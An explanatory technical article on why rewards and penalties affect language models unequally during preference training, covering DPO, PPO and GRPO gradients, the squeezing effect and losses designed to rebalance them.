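# Unequal learning from positive and negative feedback in the preference training of language models

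## Preference training and learning rates: the basic concepts

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Before it, the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and usually to imitate sample answers. Developers then adjust the model using judgements of particular responses. These judgements may come from a person who ranks several answers, a second model that predicts such rankings, or a program that checks whether an arithmetic answer is correct. Training makes well-rated responses more probable and badly rated ones less probable. This stage shapes much of a chat assistant's behaviour, including its refusal of dangerous requests.

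Reward and penalty may affect a language model unequally. Penalizing a response might change the model more than rewarding one, or the effect of one might last longer than the effect of the other. Psychologists have studied the same possibility in people and animals, using models with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. Applying those models to neural networks takes some care, because "learning rate" means different things in psychology and machine learning, and "asymmetry" has at least three possible meanings.

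### Policies, probabilities and gradient steps

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the probabilities always add up to one, raising one token's probability lowers the probability of at least one other.

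The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For an answer of a few hundred tokens that product is tiny, so practitioners work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which is a sum over tokens. Lambert gives two reasons for this in the lecture slides *Course Prereqs*: products of many small numbers underflow in a computer, and sums are easier to differentiate. The log-probability is zero when a response is certain and falls without limit as the response becomes less likely. It changes by the same amount whenever the probability changes by the same ratio, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers it as much as a drop from 0.002 to 0.001. A model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy, written π(y|x) for response y and prompt x. The term comes from reinforcement learning,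 where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Training changes the policy through the model's parameters θ, the (often billions of) numbers that determine the logits. A developer writes down a loss, a quantity that is lower when the model does better, computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

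The step size η is the optimizer's learning rate. If the loss is minus the log-probability of a response, the step makes that response more likely, which is called a positive update. Reversing the sign of the loss gives a negative update, which makes the response less likely. In the three-token example, with the scores themselves as the parameters and η = 0.5, one positive update on the second token raises its probability from 0.24 to 0.39, with most of the increase taken from the first token.

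### How ratings become updates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on human ratings, then uses its scores to train the policy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The team fitted the reward model, a language model that outputs a single number r(x, y), to these pairs. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the first, so a one-point lead gives a probability of about 73%. Only differences count, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The team then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization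 (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. A response's advantage is its score minus that estimate. The update has the same sign as the advantage, so even a response with a good score is penalized if the expected score was higher. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy, and a penalty on divergence from the starting model (the KL penalty) keeps the policy close to that model.

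*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and uses the mean reward of a group of responses as the baseline. The policy writes several responses to the same question (64 in the paper's main run), and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four, if two right answers get a reward of 1 and two wrong answers get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, associates GRPO mainly with rewards that come from a rule, such as checking the final answer, and PPO with learned reward models, but either algorithm can use either kind of reward.

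Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from labelled pairs and a frozen copy of the model, the reference. For each response in a pair, let Δ be its log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under the reference. The loss for one pair is

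−log σ(β(Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected))

where β sets how strongly training ties the policy to the reference. At the outset both Δs are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the gap widens. Nothing in the formula requires the preferred response to become more probable: the loss also improves when both responses lose probability, provided that the rejected one loses more.

In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reduces the update in policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO to a product of two factors. The first is the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely. The second is a number for how good the response was, and its sign determines whether the update moves the parameters in that direction or the opposite one. DPO's gradient has a similar form, with a plus sign for the preferred response and a minus sign for the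 rejected one.

The methods differ in where their responses come from. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, meaning that they train on responses the current model has just written. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of response pairs and is off-policy. Wang, Wang and colleagues classify the three methods the same way in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. According to *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, people who work on preference tuning often also use "on-policy" for responses that the same model wrote before preference training began. The strict sense is more useful for comparing updates, because a response that was typical of the starting model may have become rare by the time training reaches it. The distinction can matter even when the rest of the method is unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a small model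 on its own correct answers, one using answers sampled once from the starting model and the other using fresh answers from the current model. The two performed about equally well early on, when the starting and current models were still nearly the same, but fresh sampling pulled ahead later.

### The delta rule, with one rate and with two

Psychologists' models of learning update something far smaller than a network: a number Q that stands for what a person or animal expects from an option. After each outcome r, the delta rule moves Q part of the way towards it:

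Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the outcome received minus the outcome expected, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Xia, Master and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence*, fitted this rule to people aged 8 to 30 who had to learn which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct choice produced a win on 80% of trials. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and Q starts at 0.5, then with α = 0.2 a win moves Q to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and a loss moves it to 0.4. With α = 1, Q would always equal the last outcome, while with a small α it averages over many trials.

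A softmax then converts values into choice probabilities, just as it converts logits into token probabilities in a language model. Its steepness is set by a parameter that psychologists usually call β, which is unrelated to the β in DPO.

The asymmetric version uses the same rule with two learning rates, α+ when the prediction error is positive and α− when it is negative. With α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, the same win raises Q from 0.5 to 0.65, while the same loss lowers it only to 0.45. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* calls the case α+ > α− by its usual name, positivity bias. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age* writes the same asymmetry with a single α, which it multiplies by (1 − bias) after negative errors, so α = 0.3 with a bias of two thirds reproduces the numbers above.

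Whether feedback counts as positive or negative depends on the sign of the prediction error, which can differ from the sign of the outcome. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* separates four cases. A reward that arrives and a punishment that does not are both better than expected, while a missing reward and a delivered punishment are both worse. The same distinction applies in preference training, since PPO and GRPO compare a response against a baseline.

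### Two things with the name "learning rate"

α+ and α− belong to models of behaviour. A researcher records a sequence of choices and outcomes, then searches for the values of α+ and α− under which those choices would have been most probable, or for a range of plausible values. Nobody reads the rates off a brain. They therefore depend on what else the model contains, sometimes heavily. In *Learning From Success or Failure*, a standard two-rate model gave a positive rate clearly above the negative one, but when the rates could vary over the course of the task, the difference between their averages disappeared. The choices were the same in both analyses.

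The learning rate of an optimizer is a step size that the developer sets before training. *DeepSeekMath* used one millionth for its policy. The same rate applies to rewarded and penalized samples, with no separate rates η+ and η− for the two. Developers often vary the rate on a schedule, and AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, rescales the step for each parameter according to past gradients, but neither adjustment uses the label on a response.

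The two are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. REINFORCE, the ancestor of PPO and GRPO, changes parameters by α(r − b)e, where b is a baseline and e is the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. The delta rule has r − Q in place of r − b. But the delta rule changes Q itself, in proportion to the error, whereas REINFORCE changes parameters that many responses share, and these changes affect any one response only through a network and a softmax. A single learning rate for the parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that reward and penalty will change behaviour equally.

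A developer who wants something like α+ and α− has to build it into the objective. Wang and colleagues do this for DPO by multiplying the positive part of the loss by 2(1 − λ) and the negative part by 2λ. Setting λ = 0.5 gives standard DPO, while λ = 0.25 gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the same three-to-one ratio as learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1. This ratio does not guarantee that the model's behaviour shifts three times as far after a reward as after a penalty.

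### Three kinds of asymmetry

Unequal weight in the objective means that the loss multiplies rewarded and penalized responses by numbers of different size. Unequal change means that, just after an update, the probability of a response has moved further in one direction than it would have moved in the other. Unequal persistence means that more of one change than of the other remains after the model is later trained on something else.

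A toy model shows that unequal weights and unequal changes in probability can each occur without the other. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply with a prompt, its two logits are its only parameters, and it refuses with probability 0.9. One copy receives a positive update on refusal with weight 1, and a second copy receives a negative update on refusal with the same weight. With a learning rate of η = 5, which is far too large for a real network but convenient here, each update changes the gap between the logits by 1, in opposite directions. The first copy now refuses with probability 0.961 and the second with probability 0.768. The rise is 0.061 and the fall is 0.132, because a probability that starts at 0.9 has little room to increase. If the negative update has weight 0.54 instead, the fall is about 0.06, the same as the rise.

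In the persistence example, both copies start at 0.5, and a smaller step takes the first to 0.6 and the second to 0.4. The weights are equal, and so are the changes. If later training on other material brings the first copy back to 0.52 and the second only to 0.41, a fifth of the first change remains and nine tenths of the second. In the table below, the shares left after later training are assumed, while the changes after reward and penalty are calculated.

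| Starting probability of refusal | Weight on reward and penalty | Change after reward and penalty | Share left after later training | Asymmetry present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 and 1 | +0.061 and −0.132 | 50% and 50% | Change only |
| 0.9 | 1 and 0.54 | +0.061 and −0.061 | 50% and 50% | Weight only |
| 0.5 | 1 and 1 | +0.10 and −0.10 | 20% and 90% | Persistence only |

Whether two changes are equal depends on the scale used to measure them. In the last row, the rise and the fall are the same size in probability, but in log-probability the rise is 0.18 and the fall is 0.22.

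Real training also separates the three. DPO weights the two members of a pair equally, yet Lambert describes runs in which both lose probability and the rejected response loses more. The psychological models can also treat persistence as a separate quantity. One variant that Xia and colleagues tested adds a forgetting parameter f, which pulls the values of all options except the one just chosen back towards 0.5 on every trial. With f = 0.1, an unchosen option's value falls from 0.65 to 0.635 in one trial, whatever α+ and α− were when the person learned it. The two rates still affect persistence in another way. When a previously rewarded option stops being rewarded, each missing reward produces a negative prediction error, and α− sets how fast the old value falls.

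## What one update does to a rewarded and a penalized response

The refuse-or-comply example has only two outputs, so any probability one loses goes to the other. Adding a third output shows what an update does to responses that have no label. The model again has one prompt, and its only parameters are one logit per output.

### The gradient of a log-probability

Write z_j for the logit of output j. The log-probability of output y is then

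log π(y) = z_y − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

A small increase in z_y raises the first term by the full amount and the second by π(y) times that amount. A small increase in some other logit z_k leaves the first term alone and raises the second by π(k) times the amount. Hence

∂ log π(y)/∂z_y = 1 − π(y)

∂ log π(y)/∂z_k = −π(k), for every k other than y

A positive update on y raises the target's logit by η(1 − π(y)) and lowers every other logit by η times its own probability. The decreases add up to the increase, so the total movement is 2η(1 − π(y)). A negative update makes the same changes with the opposite sign. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a way of reweighting tokens in preference training, points out that in a long response, the tokens the model already predicts with confidence therefore contribute almost nothing to the update, and the few improbable ones dominate it.

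If a model gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the step size is 1, rewarding C changes the three logits by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9, and the probabilities become about 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31. Penalizing C instead changes the logits by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, and the probabilities become about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03.

Rewarding C raises its log-probability by 1.13, and penalizing it lowers its log-probability by 1.33. In plain probability, the reward has the larger effect. It adds 0.21, while the penalty removes only 0.07 because C started at 0.10. The difference in log-probability also depends on the step size. With a step of 0.01, the changes are +0.0126 and −0.0126, so a single small update is very nearly symmetric in log-probability. The asymmetry builds up over many updates, and part of it affects outputs that have no label. For example, the probability of B dropped from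 0.30 to 0.26 although the update penalized only C.

### Rewards fade and penalties persist

The table repeats each update on C three times. The "push" is the change in C's logit, without its sign.

| Update | Push when rewarding C | C afterwards | Push when penalizing C | C afterwards | B after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.0056 | 0.19 |
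| 3 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.0010 | 0.11 |

The push from a reward weakens as C becomes likely, because 1 − π(C) shrinks. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, call this negative feedback and point out that reversing the sign of the loss turns it into positive feedback, where each fall in probability strengthens the next push downwards. They hold this responsible for the quick collapse of models trained on plain penalties. The push grows only slightly, since it can never exceed 1. For an output that starts at a probability of 0.10, it can grow by only a ninth. The damage occurs because the push never fades. The log-probability has no floor, so the loss keeps pushing C down however rare it becomes. In the example, C's log-probability falls by 1.33, 1.56 and 1.70 in successive updates and approaches a steady fall of 2 per update, as C's logit drops by almost 1 each time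 and A's rises by almost 1.

In *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result for training that reuses a fixed sample. They measured an update's strength by the length of the gradient with respect to the logits. Each negative update is never weaker than the one before it, while each positive update is never stronger than the one before it if the step is small enough.

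Training usually mixes the two kinds of update, and rewards can then limit the effect of penalties. Huo and colleagues worked out where a policy settles if it trains indefinitely on a fixed mixture. Suppose A, B and C make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the rewarded samples, and 20%, 20% and 60% of the penalized ones. Rewards alone would bring the policy to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Adding penalties with a tenth of the rewards' total weight shifts the resting point to about 0.53, 0.42 and 0.04. With a fifth of the weight, the formula gives C a negative probability, which no policy can have. There is then no resting point, and C's logit keeps falling even though the rewards have five times the penalties' weight. Once the penalties outweigh the rewards, no mixture has a stable resting point. The theorem assumes fixed data and unlimited repetition, whereas real runs often stop after a few passes, so it describes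 the direction of drift better than where a given run will end.

### The squeezing effect

B's loss of probability is a small case of what Ren and Sutherland (2025) called the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Penalizing C raised A's logit by 0.6, B's logit by 0.3, and the log of the softmax denominator by 0.43. An output gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the log of the denominator, so A gained probability and B lost it. Of the 0.11 that A gained, 0.07 came from C and 0.04 from B.

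Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), explains why the largest logit rises most. A softmax probability can be lowered by reducing its own logit or by enlarging the denominator. The exponential function is steepest where it is largest, so raising the top logit enlarges the denominator faster than raising any other. A gradient step follows the steepest direction, which combines lowering the penalized logit with raising the others.

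Ren and Sutherland proved two guarantees for a single negative update in this setting. The penalized output always loses probability, and the most likely of the remaining outputs always gains. They add three trends, which hold generally but not without exception:

- Likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose.
- The effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked.
- The effect is stronger when the penalized output was already unlikely.

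For small steps, all of this follows from one condition. If the update penalizes y, another output k gains probability only when

π(k) > Σ_j π(j)² − π(y)

In the example, the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36, which A's probability exceeds but B's does not. When all outputs are equally likely, the threshold is zero and every other output gains. Concentrating the distribution increases the sum of squares, which raises the threshold, so fewer outputs exceed it. A smaller π(y) also raises the threshold because less is subtracted from the sum.

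The dependence on π(y) matters most for preference training. The push on the other logits depends on their own probabilities and hardly at all on how much probability the penalized output still has. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.666, 0.333 and 0.001. Penalizing C with a step of 1 mainly moves probability from B to A. A rises by 0.07 to 0.736, and about 99% of that gain comes from B.

Ren and Sutherland illustrated the difference with a simulated classifier that has 50 possible outputs. When the distribution was nearly flat, penalizing one output spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution with high probabilities on outputs 5 to 11. Penalizing output 11, the most likely, moved probability to its likely neighbours 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Penalizing output 42, whose probability was about one in 100,000, raised the probability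 of output 11 and lowered that of every other output, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was stronger with 1,000 outputs. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, usually from a very peaked distribution. Ren and Sutherland report the same pattern in fine-tuning runs.

A real network computes its logits from shared parameters, so an update on one response also shifts others. Ren and Sutherland break this influence into three factors: the logit gradient derived above, a measure of how strongly the network links the two responses, and a softmax normalization. A penalty can therefore squeeze probability on prompts similar to the one in the training example. When only the final layer is trained, the step size in the three-output example corresponds to the optimizer's learning rate times the squared length of the layer's input vector. If the activations in that vector are large,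 even a small learning rate can produce a large step.

### Why sampling from the current model restrains the effect

PPO and GRPO are on-policy, meaning they train on the model's own samples, so they seldom penalize a response that has become rare. In the example, the model at first writes C in one of 10 samples. This falls to one in 38 after one penalty, one in 180 after two, and about one in 1,000 after three. With a fixed dataset, the model trains on C in every pass, however rare C has become.

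*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) gives the on-policy update for response y, averaged over samples, as A(y)π(y)∇log π(y), where A(y) is the advantage. The average push on y's logit is then proportional to π(y)(1 − π(y)), which goes to zero as y becomes rare. The paper describes updates to unlikely responses as both infrequent and small, but the factor π(y) is the sampling frequency, and when the model does write a rare response, that one sample produces a full-sized push.

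When responses are sampled from the model, the average update reverses the pattern found with fixed data. For a given advantage, the average push on an output is about 0.01 when its probability is 0.01, 0.09 at 0.1, and 0.25 at 0.5, where it peaks. A penalty on a rare output therefore weakens as the output becomes rarer. A reward on a rare output starts weak and grows as the model produces that output more often, up to the peak at 0.5. Whether rewards or penalties are self-limiting thus depends on the source of the responses as well as on the loss.

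PPO and GRPO may take several steps on one batch, so the batch becomes slightly out of date. The GRPO formula provides some restraint here too, because it uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that, as a result, a penalty raises each alternative's logit in proportion to that alternative's probability times the penalized token's current probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same product and emphasizes the danger of the first factor, which boosts likelier alternatives more in a rich-get-richer process that ends in collapse. The second factor helps limit these increases because the penalized token's probability shrinks with every successful penalty.

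On-policy penalties also tend to fall on likely outputs, where squeezing is weakest. Penalizing A in the example lowers it from 0.60 to 0.44 and raises both alternatives, B to 0.44 and C to 0.12. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that when the correct answer is improbable, penalizing a wrong answer mainly raises the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. If C is correct and the model writes B, penalizing B raises A to 0.81 and lowers C from 0.10 to 0.08, so a justified penalty makes the model less likely to answer correctly.

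### Whether paired updates cancel

A serious objection to the theory is that DPO pairs every penalty with a reward for the preferred response. If an update rewards B and penalizes C with equal weight, the reward lowers A's logit by 0.6 and the penalty raises it by 0.6. The net changes to the logits of A, B and C are 0, +1 and −1, and their probabilities become about 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03. A loses probability only because B gains so much, and no squeezing occurs.

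Tuan and Wang (2024) derived the corresponding result for DPO at a single token position in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*. If the model's next-token distributions are nearly the same in the preferred and the rejected response, the direct effect on the logit of any third token is close to zero, so DPO mostly transfers probability from the rejected token to the preferred one. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pressures cancel when the contexts are identical, and say that their analysis applies where the contexts differ.

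Ren's thesis develops this reply. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so two responses to one prompt soon stop sharing a context. Ren compares a preferred response that begins "I think" with a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". The opening "I" is the same token in the same context, so its reward and penalty cancel completely. The context still matches at the second word, where, by Tuan and Wang's formula, the effects on all words except "think" and "don't" cancel. After that, the model is predicting what follows "I think" in one response and "I don't" in the other. The reward in one context offsets less and less of the penalty in the other, and squeezing can accumulate over the rest of the response.

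Ren tested this on random training sequences, using a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, with a vocabulary of 16 and fixed random features. Training on rewarded sequences alone made the predicted distributions flatter. Adding penalized sequences of the same length, with the same step size, made them more peaked. The thesis summarizes this as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." Scattering and squeezing have the same cause. A small reward for an unlikely output shifts probabilities in the opposite direction from a small penalty, so it lowers the probability of the top output and can raise that of an output that wasn't rewarded. For example, rewarding C with a step of 0.1 raises B from 0.300 to 0.302.

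The experiment shows that pairing alone does not remove squeezing. It is weaker evidence of how much squeezing remains in practice, because random sequences share far less context than two answers to the same question. In real data, the amount should depend on how soon the two responses diverge and how similarly the network represents them afterwards. The effects should nearly cancel for two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ in one digit, and cancel much less for two essays with different openings.

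### Making penalties limit themselves

Mao and colleagues designed a loss whose penalties weaken in the way that rewards do. Ordinary training compares the model's distribution with a fixed target, which gives the labelled token probability 1 and every other token 0. Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss uses a target that moves with the policy. The labelled token's target is π(y)/π_ref(y), capped at 1, where π_ref is the probability under the reference model, as in DPO. The other tokens share the remainder in proportion to their current probabilities. The label determines the sign of the update, and the push on y's logit is the gap between the target and the current probability. (The loss also divides by the length of the response.) When y is at least as likely as it was at the start, the push is the usual 1 − π(y). When y has become less likely, the push is

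π(y)(1 − π_ref(y))/π_ref(y)

which falls in a straight line to zero. The table compares the options for a penalized token that starts at 0.10.

| Current probability | Plain penalty, fixed data | Plain penalty, on-policy average | BNF penalty, fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

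As the token becomes rare, the BNF penalty shrinks in proportion to the token's probability. The on-policy average shrinks in the same way, but BNF needs no fresh sampling. Each step has the same direction as under a plain penalty, because the other tokens' logits still rise in proportion to their own probabilities. BNF therefore squeezes less in total but in the same way. Its first penalty is as strong as a plain one, even for a token that was already very unlikely in the starting model.

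Mao and colleagues compared BNF with DPO and other methods on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. BNF had the best average rank on all three across a set of chat and reasoning benchmarks, but results on individual benchmarks were mixed. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems was 78.5% before preference training, 77.0% after BNF and 70.5% after DPO. On Mistral-7B, it was 42.7% before training, 39.7% after BNF and 42.2% after DPO. In another test, they removed one response from every pair, so that no penalty had a matching reward. Llama-3-8B's win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard still rose from 36.1% to 48.4%, compared with 52.1% when it trained on complete pairs. This result is stronger evidence for the theory, because they expect plain unpaired penalties to make a model collapse. BNF differs from DPO in several ways, however, so the benchmark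 comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the fading penalty.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) came closer to isolating the harm from penalizing responses that are already improbable. It multiplies the rejected response's term in DPO by a gate that depends on how likely the response currently is. In one version, the gate is near 1 when the response's typical token probability (a geometric mean) is well above 0.10, and falls below 0.01 as that probability approaches zero. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9 and that of unrelated responses by 27.6. With the gate, preferred responses gained 1.2 and unrelated ones lost only 1.4. This fits the claim that most of the harm comes from penalizing improbable responses. But the gate also makes DPO's weight on each pair fade more slowly, which prolongs the reward for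 the preferred response, so reduced squeezing may not explain the whole gain.

Ren and Sutherland tried to avoid the problem by fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the later penalties would fall on likely outputs. After four epochs of DPO on Qwen1.5-1.8B, the resulting model's answers beat those of the standard procedure in 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. When Mouiche and Bahi applied the method to Pythia-410M, preferred responses still lost 12.2 in log-probability, slightly more than under standard DPO, though unrelated responses lost 20.3, less than under standard DPO. One likely reason is that the added fine-tuning does not make the penalties fade, so continued training can push the rejected responses back down to the low probabilities where squeezing is strongest.

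## How each training objective weighs reward and penalty

The examples with outputs A, B and C gave rewards and penalties the same weight. A real objective multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by a weight that may depend on the response's label, the other responses in the batch, and how far the policy has moved. Any inequality in these weights is in addition to the effect of the softmax.

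### DPO and the choice of unit

DPO's loss for one pair is −log σ(u), with u = β(Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected). Its gradient is −σ(−u) times the gradient of u, and because the reference model is frozen, only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of u. Rafailov and colleagues give the result, which for one pair is

∇L = −βσ(−u) [∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)]

A DPO training step adds βσ(−u) times the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and subtracts the same multiple of the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability. DPO therefore weighs the two log-probabilities equally.

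The shared factor changes during training. With β = 0.1, it starts at 0.05, falls to 0.012 if the preferred response gains 20 in log-probability relative to the rejected one, and rises to 0.088 if the preferred response loses 20. Gaps of this size are easy to reach, because a 200-token response loses 20 when each token loses about a tenth of its probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate. The factor depends on how the model currently ranks the pair, not on how strongly the labeller preferred one response, a limitation that Lambert discusses in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

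Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, concluded that DPO is unbalanced. They measured each response by a probability ratio, its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. With x1 for the preferred response and x2 for the rejected one, the loss becomes −log[x1^β/(x1^β + x2^β)], and its derivatives are

∂L/∂x1 = −βx2^β / [x1(x1^β + x2^β)]

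∂L/∂x2 = βx2^β / [x2(x1^β + x2^β)]

Apart from their signs, the two expressions differ only in the x1 or x2 in front of the bracketed sum, so the derivative for the preferred response is x2/x1 times the size of the derivative for the rejected one. Both x1 and x2 start at 1, which makes the derivatives equal in size at first. As the model learns to favor the preferred response, x2/x1 falls below 1. Feng and colleagues infer that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones, and that it teaches a model what to avoid better than what to produce. They offer no experiments of their own.

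*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the policy assigns a probability of 0.10 to the preferred response and 0.02 to the rejected one, while the reference model assigns both the same probability. The derivative for the preferred response is then one fifth (0.02/0.10) of the derivative for the rejected response.

Whether DPO's loss is more sensitive to one response than to the other depends on whether changes are measured in probability or log-probability. The loss responds to proportional changes in probability. If one response has a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.10, a change of 0.001 is 5% of the first and 1% of the second, so the loss is five times as sensitive to the first. Measured in log-probability, the loss is equally sensitive to both.

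Training adjusts the network's parameters rather than the probabilities directly, so the fivefold sensitivity does not make the rejected response lose probability five times as fast as the preferred one gains it. Suppose the two responses are single outputs in the same context, and a DPO step raises the preferred logit by 0.1 and lowers the rejected logit by 0.1. The preferred probability rises from 0.100 to 0.110, and the rejected probability falls from 0.020 to 0.018. The changes in log-probability are nearly equal in size, at +0.091 and −0.109, but the preferred response gains more than four times as much probability as the rejected one loses.

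The sensitivity also reverses when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. If the value for the preferred response (x1) is 0.02 and the value for the rejected one is 0.10, the derivative is larger for the preferred response, and Feng and colleagues note that the gradient then mainly raises x1. Their result best describes the loss surface late in training, when the policy already ranks most pairs correctly. DPO's shared factor cannot explain why rejected responses might fall much further than preferred ones rise in a real run, but the gradients it multiplies can differ in size because improbable tokens produce larger ones.

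### Losses that rebalance the pair

AdaDPO is meant to equalize the derivatives with respect to probability by replacing DPO's single β with two coefficients. The rejected response keeps β, and the preferred response gets β times the current value of x1/x2, which the code treats as a constant when computing the gradient. In the numerical case, x1/x2 is 5, which cancels the factor of one fifth. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this creates an imbalance in log-probability, where the reward has five times the penalty's weight.

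That full correction was unstable on long responses because small differences per token accumulate into huge ratios. The version in the main experiments therefore uses average log-probabilities per token and caps the ratio at 2. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the UltraFeedback preference dataset with DPO and AdaDPO, using 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each. The table gives the best result for each method.

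| Benchmark | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.01 | 8.03 |

AdaDPO had the higher length-adjusted win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations, but the higher raw win rate in only 9. The best raw win rates differ by 1.6 points, less than the reported standard deviation of 1.8, and the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap. The clearest gain is therefore in quality for a given length, on one benchmark with one model and one dataset.

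With β = 0.01, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 44.2% with a cap of 2 to 38.4% with a cap of 5 and 34.9% with a cap of 10. A higher cap lets the loss come closer to equal derivatives, so this decline counts against exact balance as the explanation. Giving the preferred response somewhat more weight may help for reasons that have little to do with balance in probability.

Other variants add a term to DPO that increases the weight on the preferred response. One adds ordinary supervised training on that response, with its own coefficient. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that with common settings of β = 0.1 and a coefficient of 1, this term's weight on the preferred response is at least ten times DPO's own. At the start of training, the total weight is 1.05 on the preferred response and 0.05 on the rejected one, a ratio of 21 to 1. The ratio then grows because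 DPO's factor shrinks while the added term's weight stays fixed. Another variant, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred response falls below its reference probability. While active, the penalty multiplies the weight on the preferred response by 1 + λ, where λ is a constant chosen by the developer.

Cho and colleagues propose a third remedy, Bounded-DPO. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its probabilities under the policy (weight λ) and the reference (weight 1 − λ). Because this average cannot fall to zero, lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss by only a limited amount. With λ = 0.5, the penalty initially has half the reward's weight per unit change in log-probability, and about an eleventh once the rejected response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability. They prove that, for a single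 pair and a loss that falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability.

### Reward models and the limits in PPO

RLHF first trains a reward model, using the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) for each pair of responses. This loss has the same form as DPO's. Its gradient raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected response's score with equal weight, σ(r_rejected − r_preferred). Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, it sets no boundary between good and bad responses. That boundary appears only when PPO subtracts the expected score.

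The policy's ideal end point is also symmetric in log-probability. Rafailov and colleagues show that the policy with the best trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference satisfies

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = r(y)/β − log Z

where Z is the same for every response to a prompt. A response that scores one point above another gains 1/β more in log-probability, wherever on the scale the two scores lie. The usual way to impose the KL penalty has the same symmetry. It subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward, so with β = 0.1, a response that has doubled in probability loses 0.07 and one that has halved gains 0.07. Any asymmetry in PPO must come from the route to this end point.

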